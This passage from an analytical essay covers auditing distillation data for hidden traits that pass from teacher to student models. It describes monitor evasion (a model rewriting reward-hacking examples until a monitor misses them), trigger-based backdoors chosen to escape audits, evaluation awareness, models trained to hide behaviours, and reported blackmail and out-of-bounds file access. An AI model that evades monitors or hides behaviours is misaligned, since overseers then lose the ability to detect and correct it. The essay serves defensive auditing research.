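With exactly $10,000 left, an auditor who followed the rule would buy the filter, could no longer afford diffing, and would miss 15.5% of cases instead of 7.8%. The rule works best for effort that can be added in small amounts, such as extra test prompts. For large audits that cannot be divided, comparing every combination that fits the budget is better.

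The auditor should also weight each route by how much harm it causes. If a triggered case did ten times as much harm as any other, adding diffing to filtering would prevent about 1.7 times as much harm as adding behavioural tests. The estimated effort for each audit should include investigating its false alarms, which accumulate across audits. Three independent audits that each wrongly flag 5% of clean students will together flag about 14% of them.

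### When audits miss the same cases

The formula multiplies miss rates, which is correct only if the audits fail independently within each route. A trait that is hard for one audit to find may also be hard for the others. In the worst case, the other audits miss everything the best audit misses, so the combined miss rate on each route equals the best audit's miss rate.

With the invented figures, filtering and behavioural tests together would then miss 21% of cases instead of 17%, and all three audits together would miss 18% instead of 8%. Adding diffing would lower the miss rate by only 3 percentage points, about a third of what the formula predicts.

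There is some evidence that different audits can miss the same behaviour. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* reports a sycophancy experiment in which the student was not trained on the words that marked agreement or correction. The student still acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect, and four audits failed to detect this in two model families. Anyone who had multiplied the audits' miss rates to estimate the chance of all four failing would have been badly overconfident.

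Audits can also share a blind spot if they use the same judge. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview describes using the same automated tools to monitor reinforcement learning and to filter SFT data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, describes a behavioural audit in which the previous model, Mythos 5, served as judge and as one of the investigators. If one model family filters the data, conducts the tests and scores them, a trait that it cannot recognise may get through every stage.

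Behavioural tests share another weakness, which is that a model may recognise any of them as a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's tools for reading activations linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the post, cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, it is hard to say how much a second set of behavioural tests would add to the first.

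The best way to allow for overlap is to measure each new audit only on the cases that existing audits missed. A developer could plant traits in a few dozen students, run every audit on all of them and record which audits fail on the same students. These joint results are more informative than a separate detection rate for each audit, though they may not carry over to traits that nobody planted.

Developers can also keep some audits independent by not using them to guide repairs. Anthropic's April report describes one such procedure. When an audit finds a problem, staff build a separate, simple test that recreates it and use that test to develop a fix. The training data for the fix comes from a third source that resembles neither the audit nor the test. If staff trained the model directly on the audit's scenarios, it might pass the audit and still misbehave elsewhere.

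### What changes the division

If the teacher and student share a base model, diffuse cases probably make up more of the total. If the example had 30% overt cases and 60% diffuse cases, filtering alone would miss 69.5%, and the second filter would gain only 1.5 points. Cloud and colleagues' number experiments depended on a shared base model. According to Nature Asia, they conclude that safety testing should go further, for instance by monitoring a model's internal mechanisms.

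Using a teacher from another model family may therefore reduce the risk with less effort than an audit would, but some risk remains. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, told a Qwen teacher to love owls, wolves or elephants and had it answer ordinary chat and maths prompts. They removed every answer that contained the animal's name or a related word, or that a judge model flagged. A Llama student trained on the remaining answers still showed a 34% preference for the animal, on average. Prasanna and colleagues suspect that a simple preference like this passes between families more easily than a complex behaviour.

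If tampering is possible, the weakest route matters more than the average over all routes, because an attacker can choose which one to use. In the example, a triggered case gets past all three audits 51% of the time (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.6), so an attacker would use a trigger, even if triggers rarely arise by accident. The auditor should put more effort into that route until it is no longer the one most likely to escape detection.

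Attackers can also lower detection rates. Anthropic tested its training monitor on realistic examples of cheating for reward, and the monitor detected about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe problem. Mythos Preview then rewrote examples that the monitor had reliably detected. After up to ten rounds of rewriting with access to the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of these examples fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against the monitor. Still, the result gives auditors who fear tampering a reason to keep the details of their audits secret. Anthropic says it has safeguards against most attacks on its training data but cannot definitively rule them out.

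An auditor should pay for diffing only if there is an earlier version of the model that probably lacks the trait. Otherwise, the miss rate in the example returns to about 17%, and the money would be better spent on testing the earlier version or training a control student with a neutral teacher.

Auditors outside the company usually have fewer choices. With behavioural tests alone, an outsider would miss 39% of the cases in the example, slightly fewer than a developer who relied on filtering alone. Outsiders can add more than this figure suggests if they and the developer miss different cases. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card that outside evaluators, not its own tests, caught recent incidents in which its models broke into real systems or read files outside their test environment.

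### Auditing the teacher first

Auditing the teacher before it writes any data can save effort. If a teacher will produce data for ten students, auditing it once takes a tenth as much effort per student as auditing each of them separately. Finding a problem at this stage also avoids wasted training. Google DeepMind infers from its work on Gemini that once developers have given a teacher a good behaviour, for example by reinforcement learning, passing it on to later models should be easier. Correcting the teacher might then help several generations of students.

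The main objection is that a teacher's behaviour does not reliably predict its students' behaviour, as the blackmail experiments with Gemma and Gemini showed. A student may also gain a related trait more strongly than the one its teacher had. An auditor who rejects every teacher with any bad score and accepts the rest will discard some good data and still miss some harmful cases.

The test also has to use the teacher as it was when it wrote the data. Many of the owl-loving teachers were ordinary models with an unusual system prompt, so testing them without that prompt would reveal nothing. The auditor therefore needs a provenance record that includes:

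- the exact version of the teacher, and how it was trained;
- its system prompt and other settings;
- how the developer chose the prompts and selected among the responses;
- what share of the responses the developer discarded, and for which prompts.

The last two items matter because selection can carry a trait even when every example comes from a reputable source, as in Aden-Ali and colleagues' experiments. Keeping a record like this takes little effort if the developer does it from the start, but it may be impossible to reconstruct later. An auditor can use it to identify likely routes and to decide which other datasets to check if one student turns out badly, though the record doesn't detect anything by itself.

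It is unclear how far back such records need to go. A teacher may have learned from another teacher, and *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* notes that nobody yet understands how much a bias weakens as it passes from model to model. Web text also contains a lot of AI output with no record of which model wrote it.

A basic audit of the teacher seems worth doing first if the developer controls the teacher or can query it. A bad result should lead to closer checks of the data and students rather than automatic rejection, and the developer should still check both after a good result.

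### Running a trial distillation

Before paying for a full training run, a developer can train a cheaper student on a sample of the data and test it. This trial distillation directly measures what a student picks up from the data. Training one small open model costs about $30.

Suppose a trial costs t, catches a harmful case with probability d, and prevents a loss of L each time it catches one. Ignoring false alarms, the trial is worth running if the chance that the data is harmful exceeds t ÷ (d × L). For a $100 trial that catches half of harmful cases and prevents a $100,000 loss each time, this threshold is 0.2%.

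Prasanna and colleagues provide the best evidence that a trial can reveal something a direct audit misses. They used 14 of the AuditBench models, each of which has a hidden behaviour and has learned not to admit it. Each model acted as a teacher by answering ordinary chat prompts, and a student, which was a copy of the Llama model the teacher was made from, learned to match the teacher's probabilities for the most likely tokens. They then asked the teachers and students 50 questions, such as what makes them different from other assistants.

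When a system prompt pressed the models directly, the teachers admitted the behaviour in 22% of answers, and the students in 65% at the stage of training when they admitted it most often. An AI auditor that had not been told about the behaviour saw three random answers and identified at least its general topic in 78% of trials with the students and 38% with the teachers.

Most of the inherited behaviour seems to have passed through harmless-looking text. One teacher became peppier over the course of a long conversation. Single answers cannot show this habit, yet the teacher's students admitted to it more than 80% of the time. In a separate comparison using ordinary fine-tuning, removing every example that visibly showed a hidden behaviour did not significantly change how often the students admitted to it.

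Distillation itself produced few false confessions. Students of a teacher with no hidden behaviour matched 12 of the 14 behaviours in at most 1.5% of answers. For the other two, forming emotional bonds with users and promoting the model's developer, the figure was 16.5%, partly because the original Llama model also made such statements under pressure.

Prasanna and colleagues suggest that a student learns about the behaviour faster than it learns to conceal it. For some behaviours, the student's admissions rose early in training and then fell, so an auditor should test the student at several stages. They argue that a developer benefits whether or not a suspect teacher's misalignment passes to a weaker student. If it does, the student may reveal it, and if it does not, the developer gets a more capable student that is safe to use. The experiments do not establish this general argument, which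 fails if the student inherits both the misalignment and the ability to hide it.

The method depends heavily on the choice of student. When the student was a smaller Llama model with a different base, it admitted the behaviour in only 18% of answers, fewer than the teachers did. The researchers therefore recommend using the suspect model's own checkpoint from before reinforcement learning as the student. Developers have such checkpoints, but outside auditors seldom do. The method also worked poorly on the AuditBench models with stronger concealment training, whose students admitted the behaviour in only 7% of answers.

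A trial can also give false reassurance if it differs too much from the full run. To save money, a developer might generate 1,000 answers and train on them 16 times. Prasanna and colleagues found that this gave a 2% preference for the teacher's animal, compared with 34% for 16,000 different answers used once, with no loss in maths performance. Repeating a small set of answers may therefore help developers limit inheritance, but a trial with few examples could miss a trait that the full dataset would pass on. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) makes a similar point in its title.

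Clarke and colleagues' German-speaking students show a different danger, because the suspect data had no effect until the researchers mixed it with clean data. The trial should therefore use:

- the same base model as the planned student, or a smaller relative if that is too expensive;
- a sample of the whole training mixture, not just the suspect batch;
- many different examples instead of a few repeated ones;
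- a control student with a neutral teacher;
- at least two or three training runs, since results can vary widely.

Auditors may eventually be able to predict the outcome from the start of training. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* measures the angle between the student's first update and the change that fine-tuning made to the teacher's weights. In a controlled setting, this angle predicted almost perfectly which traits would pass to new students, with an AUROC of 0.997. However, the paper also finds that in pretrained language models, traits tied to a single word pass to students in a different way, through similarities between tokens that different models share. For now, training the trial student and testing it is safer than relying on the angle.

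### Replacing data or deleting it

Once an audit has linked a trait to part of the data, the developer can delete that part or have another teacher answer the same prompts. The experiments on Gemini and on open models favour replacing the answers. Google DeepMind points out that replacement also keeps the prompts unchanged, so a difference between two students must come from the answers. Deletion shrinks the dataset, which can cause other problems.

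But the new teacher may pass on its own traits through the replacement answers, so the developer has to audit that teacher too. Replacement can also make the student less capable. Prasanna and colleagues replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of a strong teacher's answers with answers from the weaker, unbiased model they were about to train. The more they replaced, the weaker the animal preference became, but the student also learned less maths. Random replacement therefore offered no better trade-off than training less on the strong teacher's data. Replacing a few well-chosen answers should reduce capability less, if the auditor can identify them.

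Rewriting has similar drawbacks. When the student model paraphrased all of the teacher's answers, the preference fell from 34% to 5%, but maths accuracy fell from 77% to 53%. Paraphrasing only the prompts left maths performance intact and reduced the preference to 22%. This reduction is modest, but the method requires no knowledge of the trait.

Developers who know the trait can also ask for it in the system prompt during training, a technique called inoculation prompting. In Prasanna and colleagues' experiments, this worked much better when the prompt named the exact preference than when it mentioned a love of animals in general. Inoculation prompting can interfere with other audits. For example, Anthropic's training monitor failed to flag one kind of cheating because an inoculation prompt had described it as allowed.

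If the developer has several datasets for the same task and only a few carry the trait, training a separate student on each and relying on their consensus may keep the trait out of the answers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* attributes this approach to Narang and colleagues, but notes that each affected student still learns the trait. The approach is therefore a way to contain the trait when nobody can tell which datasets carry it.

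Replacement is usually better for a known trait with an identifiable source. Deletion makes more sense for openly harmful examples, because removing them takes little effort and the developer may not want the student to answer such prompts at all.

### What Anthropic checks

Anthropic's 2026 documents show how one large developer divides its effort. The September system card says that the training data includes synthetic data from other models, which it does not name in that description, and that Anthropic cleaned and filtered the data using deduplication and classification. The detailed review of training data concerns reinforcement learning and checks for cheating, lying about completed work, misuse of passwords and awareness of being graded. These checks are valuable, but they look for visible misconduct, much like the filtering in the invented example.

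Anthropic discovered only during training that some computer-use tasks rewarded the model for guessing passwords. It then ran a full audit and found that around half of these training environments either encouraged cheating or made it easy. Earlier checks had missed this partly because the older models they used were not capable enough to find the loopholes. A data audit can fail in the same way if the auditing model is weaker than the student.

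The behavioural audit consisted of about 4,100 sessions based on roughly 2,100 scenarios. Anthropic says the audit's likely blind spots include very long tasks, groups of interacting models and languages other than English. The company also analysed the model's activations and monitored how staff used it. It says that no feasible number of test sessions could characterise very rare behaviours well.

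The April risk report explains why Anthropic does not rely on data checks alone. It separates misalignment that should leave visible signs in post-training data from misalignment that would not. The second group includes behaviour that survives from pretraining and behaviour that arises from many examples "where each datum may appear individually benign". That description would cover many diffuse inherited traits, although the report's list does not name subliminal learning. Anthropic expects misalignment from these sources to be less severe at current capabilities, because it sees no reason for them to produce consistent or strategic misconduct. Cloud and colleagues' experiments give some reason to doubt this, since misaligned teachers produced students that misbehaved across many unrelated questions.

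Anthropic believes that blackmail in Claude models comes from pretraining, whereas Google DeepMind traced it in Gemini mostly to SFT responses. Both may be right about their own models, in which case an audit of SFT data could find the main source of the behaviour in Gemini but not in Claude.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* makes two separate arguments, one based on the training process and the other on tests of the finished model. It concludes that the training process is "somewhat unlikely" to have produced unknown misalignment across most situations. Based on its alignment assessment, it calls severe misalignment of this kind "unlikely". The wording suggests slightly more confidence in the audits of the model, which is reasonable if some causes leave no sign in the data.

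### What outsiders may see

Outside auditors mostly examine the model or the developer's account of it. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 has sections on testing by the UK AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation. According to the September card, external evaluators test versions of a model with or without training to make it harmless, but this general description does not mention access to training data.

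Some reviews involve no access to the model either. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic has since announced broader access for independent evaluators, and the reviewers expect different terms in future. Reviewers who see only a report can find gaps in its argument, but they cannot discover a trait that the developer's own audits missed.

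### What the law requires

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires most providers of general-purpose models to document where their training data came from and how they filtered it, and to publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, including by adversarial testing. The accompanying voluntary code of practice calls for giving independent outside evaluators adequate free access to models, including the most capable versions and those with the fewest safety mitigations.

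California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and to summarise those assessments when they release a new frontier model. It does not require them to audit their training data. Another Californian law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets, including whether they used synthetic data. Anthropic has a single compliance framework for the Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU code.

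These rules encourage some useful habits, especially keeping provenance records. But a developer could probably comply with all of them without testing a teacher for harmful traits, running a trial distillation or letting an outsider compare a student with its earlier version.
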